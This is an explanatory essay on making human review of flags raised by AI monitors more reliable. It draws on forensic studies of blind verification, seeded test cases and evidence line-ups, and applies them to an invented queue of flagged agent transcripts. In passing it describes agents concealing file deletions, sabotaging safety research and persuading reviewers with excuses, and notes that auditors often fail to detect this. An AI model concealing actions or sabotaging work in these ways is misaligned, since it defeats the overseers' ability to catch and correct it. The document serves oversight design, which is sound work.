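Controlling the order in which a reviewer sees evidence protects their judgment from some kinds of context, but the developer still depends on one person. In the invented queue of 1,000 flags, the balanced reviewer calls 135 cases genuine and is right about only 40. The developer could have someone else read those 135 cases before it acts on any of them.

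Blind verification is a second review by someone who does not know the first verdict. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does it. In a typical firearms case there, the second examiner can read the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides both.

### What the second reader should not know

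The first reader's notes can reveal her verdict even when the screen hides it. The second reader shouldn't see which passages the first reader highlighted, how confident she was, or what she asked the case manager, but should get any document that those questions turned up. In the log-file case, nobody found the rule about keeping logs for 30 days until the first reader asked. The case manager should include that rule in the second reader's file from the start, with no sign that anyone requested it.

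The first reader's identity matters too. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, studied pairs of examiners working on real cases. A higher-status examiner's conclusion had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final one. This may be because senior examiners are right more often, but Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, note that knowing the first conclusion suppressed disagreement most when the first examiner outranked the second.

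If a developer sends only cases with positive verdicts for a second reading, every second reader knows what the first reader decided. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, recommend giving verifiers a mix of conclusions for this reason.

A 2023 proficiency test shows how strong such expectations can be. Firearms examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun that had fired none of them. One bullet was easy to rule out, but 19% of the answers on the other three were false matches. Scurich and Albright report that some participants had assumed at least one bullet must match.

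The wording of the request can also bias the second reader. When the US ballistics database links two crimes, the output sent to the laboratory includes the statement that the "lead must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". A developer should always ask its second reader to judge a case rather than confirm it.

### Which errors an independent reader would catch

Ulery and colleagues had 169 fingerprint examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. On average, 23 examiners saw each pair, so the researchers could work out how often a second examiner would have made the same mistake as the first.

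Examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. According to the counts in a follow-up paper, other examiners compared those six pairs 143 times without repeating the error. A blind second examiner would almost certainly have disagreed with all six verdicts.

Examiners wrongly excluded a true match much more often, in 7.5% of comparisons, and colleagues sometimes made the same mistake. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months. The examiners did not know they had seen the prints before, and they repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions. The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19%. Part of this advantage comes from differences in skill. The examiners most prone to wrong exclusions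 make a large share of them, so a colleague chosen at random will probably do better.

A second reading can show that a verdict is doubtful but still leave someone to find the right one. When the examiners saw the prints from their own 226 wrong exclusions again, they changed 158 of the verdicts but correctly declared a match in only 47. In the other 111 cases, they decided that the prints did not allow a conclusion.

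Suppose the 135 cases with positive verdicts go to a second reader who doesn't know the first verdict, is as accurate as the balanced reviewer, and makes mistakes independently of the first reader. She confirms the verdict in 80% of the 40 real cases (32) and 10% of the 95 harmless ones (about 10). Of the verdicts she confirms, 77% are right, compared with 30% of the original 135.

### Is a non-blind check worse than none?

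Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective". They argue that a second examiner who knows the first conclusion tends to reinforce errors, and that her agreement then looks like independent support. In the 2023 test, one participant who reported a false match had asked a colleague to check it. The colleague knew the conclusion and agreed without discussion.

The main evidence for their view is a study by Mattijssen and colleagues. Second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of conclusions when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion, and 12.5% when they did. Disagreement seems rare in everyday work. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 72% of participants said a verifier rarely disagreed with them, and 22% said it never happened.

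Knowing the first conclusion evidently makes people less likely to dispute it. We can't tell whether the extra disputes were useful, because nobody knew the correct answers in the casework study. The examiners were also judging how strong the evidence was, so some of the 42.3% may have been reasonable differences of degree.

An experiment with known answers gives a more favourable picture of non-blind checks. In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) sent fingerprint examiners identifications that other participants had made and asked whether they agreed. A second group also read that someone had already verified the identification.

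| What the examiner knew | Correct identifications endorsed | Wrong identifications endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| The identification | 487 of 517 (94%) | 0 of 15 |
| The identification and an earlier verification | 178 of 244 (73%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

These examiners clearly did not endorse whatever they saw, but most of the errors may have been easy to spot. Of the 42 wrong identifications in the experiment, 35 looked like clerical slips, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right. The examiners also knew they were taking part in a study, and no group checked the same identifications blind.

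The second group endorsed fewer correct identifications and more often said they couldn't decide. Its prints were different, which may explain some of the change, but another experiment on fingerprint verification found something similar. Specialists who believed an internationally recognised expert had already reached a conclusion gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than specialists with no context. Laypeople in a similar experiment were more easily led into mistakes. An earlier verdict can apparently make an expert more cautious as well as more compliant.

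A non-blind check can therefore be much better than no check, or useless, depending on who does it. Suppose the second reader endorses 95% of the verdicts she is shown, whether the case is real or harmless. She confirms 38 real cases and about 90 harmless ones, so 30% of the surviving verdicts are right, the same as before the check. The developer has paid for 135 readings and lost two real cases.

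The check does more damage if the developer believes the second reader worked independently. The developer will then think 77% of the confirmed cases are genuine when 30% are, and might retrain a model on that basis. In that case, Scurich and Albright are right that the check is worse than no check. By contrast, a reader who performed like the second group in the Miami-Dade experiment would confirm 29 real cases and only three harmless ones.

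If the second reader knows the first verdict, a high rate of agreement could mean that the first reader is excellent or that the second is deferring, and the developer can't easily tell which. Hiding the first verdict rules out deference and adds little work, since the second reader has to open the transcript anyway.

### Checking the flags that the first reader cleared

Rereading only the positive verdicts can remove false accusations, but it can't recover misbehaviour that the first reader explained away. The 865 flags she cleared include 10 of the 50 real cases. A blind second reader of the 135 positive verdicts wrongly clears another eight, which brings the total missed to 18.

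Fingerprint laboratories often have the same gap. The professional guidelines that Ulery and colleagues cite require a second examiner for matches but make one optional for exclusions, even though wrong exclusions are more common than wrong matches. In the follow-up, Ulery and colleagues estimate that blind checks of every exclusion would have cut the rate of wrong exclusions from 8.8% to 1.7%.

A developer that can't reread all 865 cleared flags could take a random sample. A sample of 100 contains about one of the 10 missed cases on average, and about three samples in ten contain none. The second reader would also wrongly call about 10 of the harmless flags in the sample genuine. The sample is therefore an inefficient way to find missed cases, but including cleared flags keeps the second reader from guessing what the first one decided. Over many months, it would also give a rough idea of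 how often the first readers miss genuine cases.

The developer could find more missed cases by rereading the cleared flags that the first reader found most suspicious. In the bell-curve model behind the invented queue, the 100 cleared flags closest to her cut-off contain about five of the 10 missed cases. The software could select these flags using the probabilities she recorded, without showing them to anyone.

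Giving the second reader only flags near the cut-off would miss cases that the first reviewer dismissed with confidence. Ulery and colleagues counted 450 wrong exclusions of fingerprints that examiners considered good enough for identification, and examiners had rated 13 of those comparisons as very easy or obvious. A sensible sample would therefore include some flags near the cut-off and some chosen at random.

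Rereading 135 positive verdicts and 100 cleared flags adds 235 readings. People at Anthropic manage 50 a week, so this would take almost five weeks on top of the 20 needed for the first reading. A smaller programme could reread only the cases that might lead to retraining or a delayed release, mixed with enough cleared flags that the second reader can't infer the first verdict.

### Must both agree, or is one enough?

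To combine the two verdicts, the developer must choose whether to call a case genuine only when both readers do or whenever either does. The table assumes that both readers are as good as the balanced reviewer and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Extra readings | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | Harmless cases called genuine | Positive verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
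| One reader | 0 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Both must agree | 135 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 77% |
| Either is enough | 865 | 48 | 2 | 181 | 21% |

Requiring agreement takes far fewer readings, because the second reader can skip everything the first one cleared, and this probably makes it the more tempting rule. It does better when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, with total harm of 28 units against 183 for the either-is-enough rule. If a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms, the either-is-enough rule does better, with 281 units against 910. If a miss is as harmful as 10 false alarms, the two rules do about equally well, and neither is much better than a single reader.

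The developer can set different rules for different responses to a flag. One reader's suspicion could be enough to pause an agent or look for the same pattern elsewhere, since both steps are easy to undo. Retraining a model for deception could require both readers to find deception. This is a proposal, and the right division depends on how severe the suspected misbehaviour is.

A second reader helps less when both readers find the cases difficult. Suppose they perform like Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, who caught 51% of sabotaged research and wrongly accused 31% of honest research. If both must agree, they catch 13 of the 50 real cases but also make accusations in 91 harmless ones, so only one accusation in eight is right. A developer in that position would gain more from better evidence, such as replays, than from more readers.

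### When both readers make the same mistake

All these figures assume that the two readers make errors independently. Ulery and colleagues checked this assumption for wrong exclusions. Two examiners both wrongly excluded the same true match 0.85% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if their errors had been independent, because some prints misled many people. In one pair, the finger had apparently twisted as it touched the surface, and 13 of 29 examiners wrongly excluded the match.

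Suppose flag reviewers are like fingerprint examiners, and the second reader is three times as likely to make either kind of error on a case the first reader got wrong. If both must agree to confirm a flag, they wrongly confirm about 29 harmless cases instead of 10, and 56% of their positive verdicts are right instead of 77%. If one positive verdict is enough, they miss six real cases instead of two. The factor of three comes from fingerprints, and nobody has measured it for transcripts. It could well be higher there, because an honest agent's log can look sinister to any reader.

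Hiding the first verdict does not reduce errors of this kind. The developer can reduce them only by changing what the readers see or by choosing different readers.

Two readers who never speak to each other can still share a bias if they receive the same briefing, as in the bias cascades Dror describes. If both first read an AI summary that calls the agent evasive, their agreement may come more from the summary than from the evidence. The second reader therefore needs the same masking as the first.

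Colleagues may also share training and habits. *Report of Findings RISCL*, a review of Rhode Island's state crime laboratory, found that all three of its firearms examiners had made misidentifications in the same case, in the original examination, the verification or both, so no examiner there was left to notice the mistake. Some of them may have deferred to a colleague.

### Choosing the second reader

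A reader from another team is less likely to have heard the office rumours about a model or to have learned the first reader's rules of thumb. She may care less about the release date if her work doesn't depend on it. Ulery and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers with complementary skills. For a flag about deleted tests, the developer might pair a safety researcher with a software engineer who knows how often people delete tests for ordinary reasons.

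Using a reader from an outside organisation would also remove loyalty to the employer, but the organisation may have its own interests, and a company that pays for the review can choose whom to hire. Outside readers need access to confidential code and user data, and they know less about the company's tools. If they receive too little context, they will make more errors, and the developer could wrongly dismiss their disagreement as ignorance. The case manager should answer their questions as she would a colleague's.

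An outside reader can still be wrong, as the court-appointed expert was in the Mayfield case. The Spanish police, who reached the right answer, had their own suspect's prints to compare, so they contributed new evidence as well as a new opinion.

Running an AI second reader on all 865 cleared flags is affordable, and a developer can control exactly what information it receives. If it were as accurate as the balanced reviewer and made independent errors, it would pick out about 94 of the cleared flags, including eight of the 10 missed cases. A person could then read only those transcripts.

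The weakness of this plan is that an AI second reader may not be independent. Every transcript in the queue is there because a monitor found it suspicious, so an AI reader that resembles the monitor might flag nearly all of them again. A different model with different instructions might do better, but it could still share faults that are common among language models. METR also warns that a model can adopt the agent's point of view, and an AI reader that did so would clear the same cases in which the agent's excuse had already persuaded the first reader.

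For now, an AI reader seems more useful for choosing which cases a second person reads than as a deciding vote. If its verdict differs from the first reviewer's, the case can go to another person, mixed in with other cases so that she doesn't know why she received it. Xu and colleagues found that people and a model detected different signs of sabotage, which gives some reason to expect such differences to be informative.

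### Settling disagreements

In the example, the second reader rejects about 94 of the 135 positive verdicts, including eight that are correct. The developer therefore needs a way to settle disputes that doesn't default to the more senior or more confident person.

At the Houston laboratory, two firearms examiners finish their work and a manager reviews and records both conclusions before the examiners discuss them. The laboratory has a written policy on consultation and conflict resolution for any remaining disagreement. *Blind testing in firearms* dates the policy to 2018. Recording both verdicts first preserves evidence of any initial disagreement, but rank can still decide the discussion, as it may have in the cases Mattijssen and colleagues studied.

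Flag reviewers could exchange evidence before they exchange opinions. In this untested proposal, the case manager compares the two readers' forms to see whether they disagree about what the agent did, whether it had permission, or why it did it. She then sends each reader the passages the other cited, without the other's name, verdict or argument. As in the staged review, a reader can change her figure only by pointing to something in the record.

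In the log-file case, the first reviewer lowered her estimate of concealment from 60% to 20% after she found the warning that the disk was nearly full. A second reader who missed the warning might stay at 60%. The case manager could send the second reader the warning and the list of file sizes, and ask whether they change her estimate. If she then lowers it, the evidence has persuaded her without her knowing what the first reviewer concluded.

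When both readers have seen the same passages and still disagree, a third person can read the case. She should receive it as an ordinary flag, because if she knows she is breaking a tie, she also knows the case is contentious. If two people read the whole queue and a third settled every split, the majority would catch 45 of the 50 real cases and misjudge 27 harmless runs as real cases, assuming the readers' errors are independent.

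That assumption is least safe for disputed cases, which tend to be the difficult ones. Ulery and colleagues found that a second examiner reproduced 85% of matches that the first had rated as medium difficulty or easier, but only 55% of those rated difficult. A third reader's deciding verdict might be close to a guess. The person who decides what to do about the agent should therefore see all the recorded figures as well as the majority verdict.

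Whoever combines the two readers' verdicts should not multiply their likelihood ratios, because both readers judged the same transcript. If each judges the transcript four times as likely under misbehaviour as under innocent behaviour, they have not shown that it is sixteen times as likely. A figure between their estimates is safer.

Some disputes, particularly those about intent, will have no answer, so the developer should make sure readers know that they may answer "undetermined". One examiner in the 2023 firearms test had planned to report an inconclusive result but chose the nearest definite answer because they mistakenly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results.

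## Measuring how biased the reviewers are

The evidence for the staged order and the blind second reading comes from other fields, because nobody has published a test of flag reviewers. A developer that adopts them should check whether they work with its own staff. It can run an experiment to measure how far irrelevant information shifts reviewers' verdicts, and it can plant cases with known answers in their ordinary work to measure how often the verdicts are wrong.

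### Same transcripts, different background

The experiment could give reviewers some transcripts that show real misconduct and some that are harmless, each with one sentence of background. That sentence is suspicious (another team caught this model deceiving a user last month), reassuring (an audit last month found no misconduct by the model) or neutral (the day of the week on which the agent ran). Software pairs sentences with transcripts at random, so that different reviewers see the same transcript with each of the three sentences, and no reviewer reads the same transcript twice.

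Each sentence appears with equal numbers of genuine and harmless transcripts, so within the experiment it doesn't help identify the right answer. Reviewers don't know this, so they should start from even odds when giving their probabilities, as in the staged review. If their probabilities are still higher with the suspicious sentence, the model's reputation has affected how they read the evidence.

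The main outcomes are reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates when judging intent, and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from those rates. The results in this table are invented.

| Background and its effect | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Suspicious, and reviewers want less proof | 88% | 30% | 1.7 | −0.33 |
| Suspicious, and reviewers read less carefully | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |
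| Reassuring, and reviewers want more proof | 70% | 12% | 1.7 | 0.33 |

An experiment that counted only false alarms could not distinguish between reviewers who require less proof and reviewers who decide early and skim the remaining evidence. Both groups wrongly accuse 30% of the harmless agents, but the skimmers also miss more of the guilty ones.

Reviewers' confidence also matters, because the developer acts on probabilities. A rumour that raises a reviewer's estimate from 60% to 75% doesn't change her verdict but could push the case over a cut-off. The organisers can also check whether her estimates are well calibrated. If half the transcripts are genuine, about 80% of those she rates as 80% likely to be genuine should be.

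Reviewers should also answer the questions about conduct and permission. Background should change these answers less than it changes the answers about intent. A large shift in the answers about conduct would suggest that reviewers are not reading the log properly.

The transcripts need to vary in difficulty, since blatant cases can hide a bias that affects doubtful ones. In very hard cases, reviewers would have almost no sensitivity to begin with, so context could barely reduce it. Shenoy and colleagues, for example, found that human auditors did not reliably beat chance at spotting sabotaged AI safety research.

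The background sentences are false for some transcripts, so reviewers should agree beforehand to exercises that may include invented information, and be told afterwards what was invented. Reviewers who know they are in a study may not believe what they read, which may weaken the effect. But the alternative is to put false information into real cases, where a wrong verdict could let a misbehaving agent continue.

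### Who decides the right answer

The log shows what the agent did, and the instructions usually show whether it had permission. The best available answers about intent come from replays, such as the test of whether an agent still hides a deletion when the user plans to check. Whoever sets the correct answers should finish before the software attaches any background, and should not also be a reviewer.

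A panel of experts is a weaker substitute for a replay, because a log that looks sinister to the reviewers may look sinister to the panel too. Mislabelled transcripts also distort the results. Suppose 6% of the supposedly harmless transcripts contain real misbehaviour, which is the share METR expects among the unread runs in its collection. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would then appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 24%. The comparison between backgrounds would be less distorted, because the same mislabelled transcripts appear with all three background sentences.

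The official answer to a test case can be wrong, even when the evidence is physical. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a test sample that should have contained only cocaine. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it. When several good reviewers reject the official answer to a transcript, the organisers should re-examine that answer before marking anyone wrong.

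Transcripts with no settled answer are still worth including. If reviewers call an ambiguous run deceptive more often after the suspicious sentence than after the neutral one, the sentence has biased them, whichever verdict is right. The organisers should analyse these transcripts separately, because calculating hit rates and d′ requires knowing the right answer.

### How many readings it takes

Suppose reviewers wrongly accuse 20% of harmless agents after the neutral sentence, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 30% after the suspicious one. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each group is

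n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-alarm rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 20% and 30%, the result is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 harmless transcripts in each group. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70% would take about another 290 genuinely harmful transcripts in each group. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 40% would take only about 80 judgments per group, but detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take nearly 1,100.

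These figures assume that every judgment is independent, as if 290 different people each read one transcript. But each reviewer would read several, and someone who is suspicious of one transcript tends to be suspicious of others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are. If each reviewer judges 20 harmless transcripts and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 840 judgments, or 42 reviewers, for a total of 126 across the three backgrounds.

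A developer probably can't spare that many people, but it can use fewer if every reviewer receives all three backgrounds on different transcripts. A reviewer's general suspiciousness then raises her false alarms equally under each background, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With ten harmless and ten genuine transcripts per background, each reviewer reads 60, and 29 reviewers supply the 290 judgments of each type. The 1,740 readings would take 870 hours at half an hour each, or 35 weeks at Anthropic's rate of 50 a week. The developer would need more reviewers if background sways some people much more than others. Several developers could share the work or recruit software engineers from outside, though outsiders may respond differently from people who review flags every week.

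Testing a remedy takes even more judgments. To find out whether the staged order removes a ten-point rise in false alarms, the organisers would compare the suspicious and neutral sentences under both the ordinary and the staged procedure, with about 540 judgments of harmless items in each of the four combinations.

An easier test could be run during live work, without giving reviewers false information. For each real flag, the software could show the reviewer the monitor's score either before or after she records her first figure, with the order chosen at random. With 25 readings a week in each group, a developer would have 300 per group after 12 weeks, roughly enough to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in how often reviewers call a flag genuine, if the rate is around 20% without the score. This test measures how much the score changes reviewers' verdicts, but it can't show which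 verdicts are right.

### Planted cases in ordinary work

Reviewers may take more care in an experiment than in their usual work. Seeded cases, which have known answers and are mixed in with real flags, test reviewers while they do that work. Other fields have used this method for years.

The Houston laboratory mixes mock cases into its analysts' work. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 mock cases and analysts completed 901. The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, and analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests. By 2018 it aimed for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework. A separate division that reports directly to senior management prepares the cases. Supplies cost little except for blood samples, but the laboratory's experience suggests that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

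Some of the mock cases contain nothing to find. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of 317 planted blood samples contained no alcohol. If a laboratory planted only positive samples, it could not use them to detect an analyst who reported alcohol in every sample.

The perfect record is weaker evidence about difficult judgments, because about three-quarters of the 901 cases were blood or drug tests, where a chemical analysis supplies much of the answer. Comparing bullets and cartridge cases depends more on the examiner's judgment, as reading a flag does. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 mock cases from the same laboratory, in which examiners declared no false matches or false exclusions. But of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, they called 225 inconclusive. The rate was 74% when the items came from different guns and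 31% when they came from the same gun. The laboratory deliberately chose hard cases, and it counts an inconclusive result as satisfactory if it is technically sound.

Airports test their screeners far more often. Software projects fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener at once whether she caught or missed one. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that American airports check each screener's results monthly and retrain anyone who finds less than a target share of the fake weapons. Officials may also replace weapon images that nearly everyone spots, and reassess those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard to spot.

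Pistillo and colleagues propose counting the planted flaws that get past both monitors and reviewers. As precedents, they cite airports and American clinical laboratories, which face sanctions if they don't process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, such as requests to start a large training run, and counting how many the responsible staff override.

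A combined miss rate is the right figure for a government that wants to know whether problems get through, but it is a poor measure of the reviewers. At Anthropic, people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If the filters chose these at random and 1,000 planted flaws all raised flags, people would read, on average, 0.5 of them. The filters presumably do much better than chance, but most of the misses could still happen before a person sees anything. To measure its reviewers, a developer has to put planted flaws directly into their queue and run the end-to-end test separately.

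### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers catch all of the first 59 genuine seeds. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 5%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a miss rule out miss rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 cases in a row without a miss. One miss among the 59 raises the limit to about 8%, and the developer would then need a total of 93 cases, with no further misses, to bring it back to 5%.

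At Houston's rate of 5%, a team that reads 50 flags a week would receive two or three seeds. If half of them were genuine, it would take about 47 weeks to collect 59 genuine ones. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine versions of the deleted test would mostly show that reviewers can recognise a deleted test, and one careful reviewer's record is little evidence of how her colleagues perform. Adding more seeds would not show how reviewers handle kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant.

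Reviewers with low average error rates on both genuine and harmless seeds could still be biased if they are too harsh on one model and too lenient on another. The developer therefore needs the randomised comparison as well.

### Line-ups

An evidence line-up builds a test into each real case. A fingerprint examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and with several others, called fillers, that are known not to match. She doesn't know which print is the suspect's, so a rumour about the suspect can't make her favour it. If she chooses a filler, the laboratory knows at once that she made a mistake.

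*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports in its abstract that line-ups neutralised the effect of background information on novices, and that using them only to verify an earlier decision would also help. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) describes two experiments with less encouraging results. In the larger one, 347 undergraduates watched a short training video and then judged eight crime-scene prints. Some compared each print with a single suspect's print, while others compared it with a line-up of the suspect's print and three fillers.

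| Choice | Single suspect | Line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect's print | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| A filler, when the suspect was guilty | – | 40.8% |
| Innocent suspect's print | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| A filler, when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% |

Choosing the suspect's print was stronger evidence of guilt in the line-up. Students were 1.9 times as likely to choose a guilty suspect's print as an innocent one's in the ordinary comparison, and 2.9 times as likely in the line-up. But the fillers drew choices away from both guilty and innocent suspects, so students also identified far fewer guilty suspects. By the formula used earlier, d′ was about 0.8 in both procedures. An answer of "no match" was weaker evidence of innocence in the line-up, where students gave it 1.3 times as often for innocent suspects as for guilty ones, compared with 2 times as often in the ordinary comparison.

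Students learned of their mistake whenever they chose a filler, and supporters of line-ups had expected this feedback to reduce overconfidence. Instead, students using line-ups were more overconfident when they declared a match, as were forensic science students in the second experiment. This is probably because fillers make the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. A programming error also gave the two groups of undergraduates slightly different instructions for rating their confidence.

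Professionals react more cautiously. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers when they used line-ups. They seldom made errors, but the line-ups exposed a few that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

A line-up for transcripts might mix the flagged run with four runs on similar tasks that the developer has confirmed are harmless. In the log-file case, these could be runs in which other agents deleted files while tidying up. The reader would not know which run the monitor had flagged. She would judge each run separately and could call any number of them genuine problems, including none, so she should be less tempted to pick whichever looks worst. If she found all five deletions equally suspicious, the developer would learn that the deletion alone was poor evidence of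 concealment.

Nobody has tested this. One wrong verdict on a filler should not discredit a reader, because someone who wrongly accuses 10% of harmless agents has a 34% chance of accusing at least one of the four fillers. The developer should count errors over many line-ups and treat the total as an estimate. In the student experiment, when the suspect was innocent, each filler received 20% of the choices and the suspect received only 13%, so errors on fillers would have overstated the risk to innocent suspects.

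Each transcript line-up takes five readings instead of one, so it makes the most sense for the second reading of a case that could lead to retraining. It would also keep the second reader from guessing that somebody had already called the flagged run genuine.

### How these tests go wrong

Reviewers may recognise planted cases. Houston's analysts identified 11% of the planted drug cases but only 3% of the planted blood samples, sometimes because the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was part of a test, although she had never examined it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a planted case and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess, which helps it measure how often they recognise the tests.

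Recognition doesn't always distort the results much. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. About one image in six looked artificial. Weapons were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to the other objects, but not when they seemed to pass through solid objects. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

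Suspecting a seed is more dangerous when reviewing flags, because a reviewer can explain the flag away as only a test. Reviewers should be allowed to record that suspicion, but they should never close a case or handle it differently because of it. The developer can then report its results both with and without the seeds that reviewers recognised.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 American study, laboratories made more errors of both types on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew to be tests. In covert tests at American airports, volunteers try to carry prohibited items past the screeners. GAO reported that when an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. GAO noted in 2019 that the presence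 of a test coordinator at the checkpoint may have warned screeners. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect planted flaws to make detection look better than it is.

Seeds can change the base rate, which can shift the reviewers' criterion. If 5% of 50 weekly flags are genuine, adding five genuine seeds raises the share to 14%. Reviewers who learn that genuine cases are common may catch more of them but also make more false accusations. Airports use this effect deliberately, because frequent fictitious weapons and immediate feedback help keep screeners alert. A developer might want the same benefit, but its measurements would then describe reviewers in a seeded queue and might not hold if the seeding stopped. Matching the seeds to the real base rate avoids this problem but requires many more seeds, 1,180 in total to include 59 genuine ones.

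Scoring can itself bias reviewers. Judging them only on the genuine seeds they catch, as airports do when they set a target for fictitious weapons, rewards suspicion. Reviewers also have a reason to avoid deciding if "undetermined" never counts as a mistake.

One remedy is to score the probability each reviewer records. If she gives a probability p, her penalty is (1 − p)² when the case is genuine and p² when it is harmless. A reviewer who thinks a case is 70% likely to be genuine can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes, however suspicious or charitable her manager is. This works only if she knows whether to start from even odds or from the real base rate, and the scorer marks her on the same basis.

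### Figures to track

A team could follow a short list of figures every quarter.

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Hit rate on genuine seeds, with the highest miss rate the data allow | Explaining away |
| False-alarm rate on harmless seeds | Over-reading |
| d′ and criterion | Whether accuracy or the standard of proof has changed |
| Difference in verdicts when reviewers see the monitor's score early or late | Influence of the score |
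| Share of "undetermined" verdicts, separately for genuine and harmless seeds | Avoidance of hard cases |
| Share of seeds that reviewers recognised | How far to trust the seed results |
| Time from action to flag, flag to reading, and reading to remedy | Overload |

Pistillo and colleagues propose the three time lags in the last row, and suggest that governments treat a sudden increase as a warning sign. In a study of bias, a longer lag between a flag being raised and a reviewer reading it can also mean that reviewers are hurrying.

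The team should report the number of cases behind every figure and be cautious about ranking individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 genuine seeds has a hit rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With so few cases, differences between reviewers are mostly luck. A reviewer who fears for her job after two misses also has a reason to start calling everything genuine.

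Someone also has to check that all the test results are submitted. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports had sent in no results from their fictitious-weapon tests in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because of incompatible software. No official was checking whether every airport had reported, though GAO later recorded its recommendation on complete data as implemented. In a flag-review team, this job should go to someone who doesn't review flags and isn't responsible for the release date.
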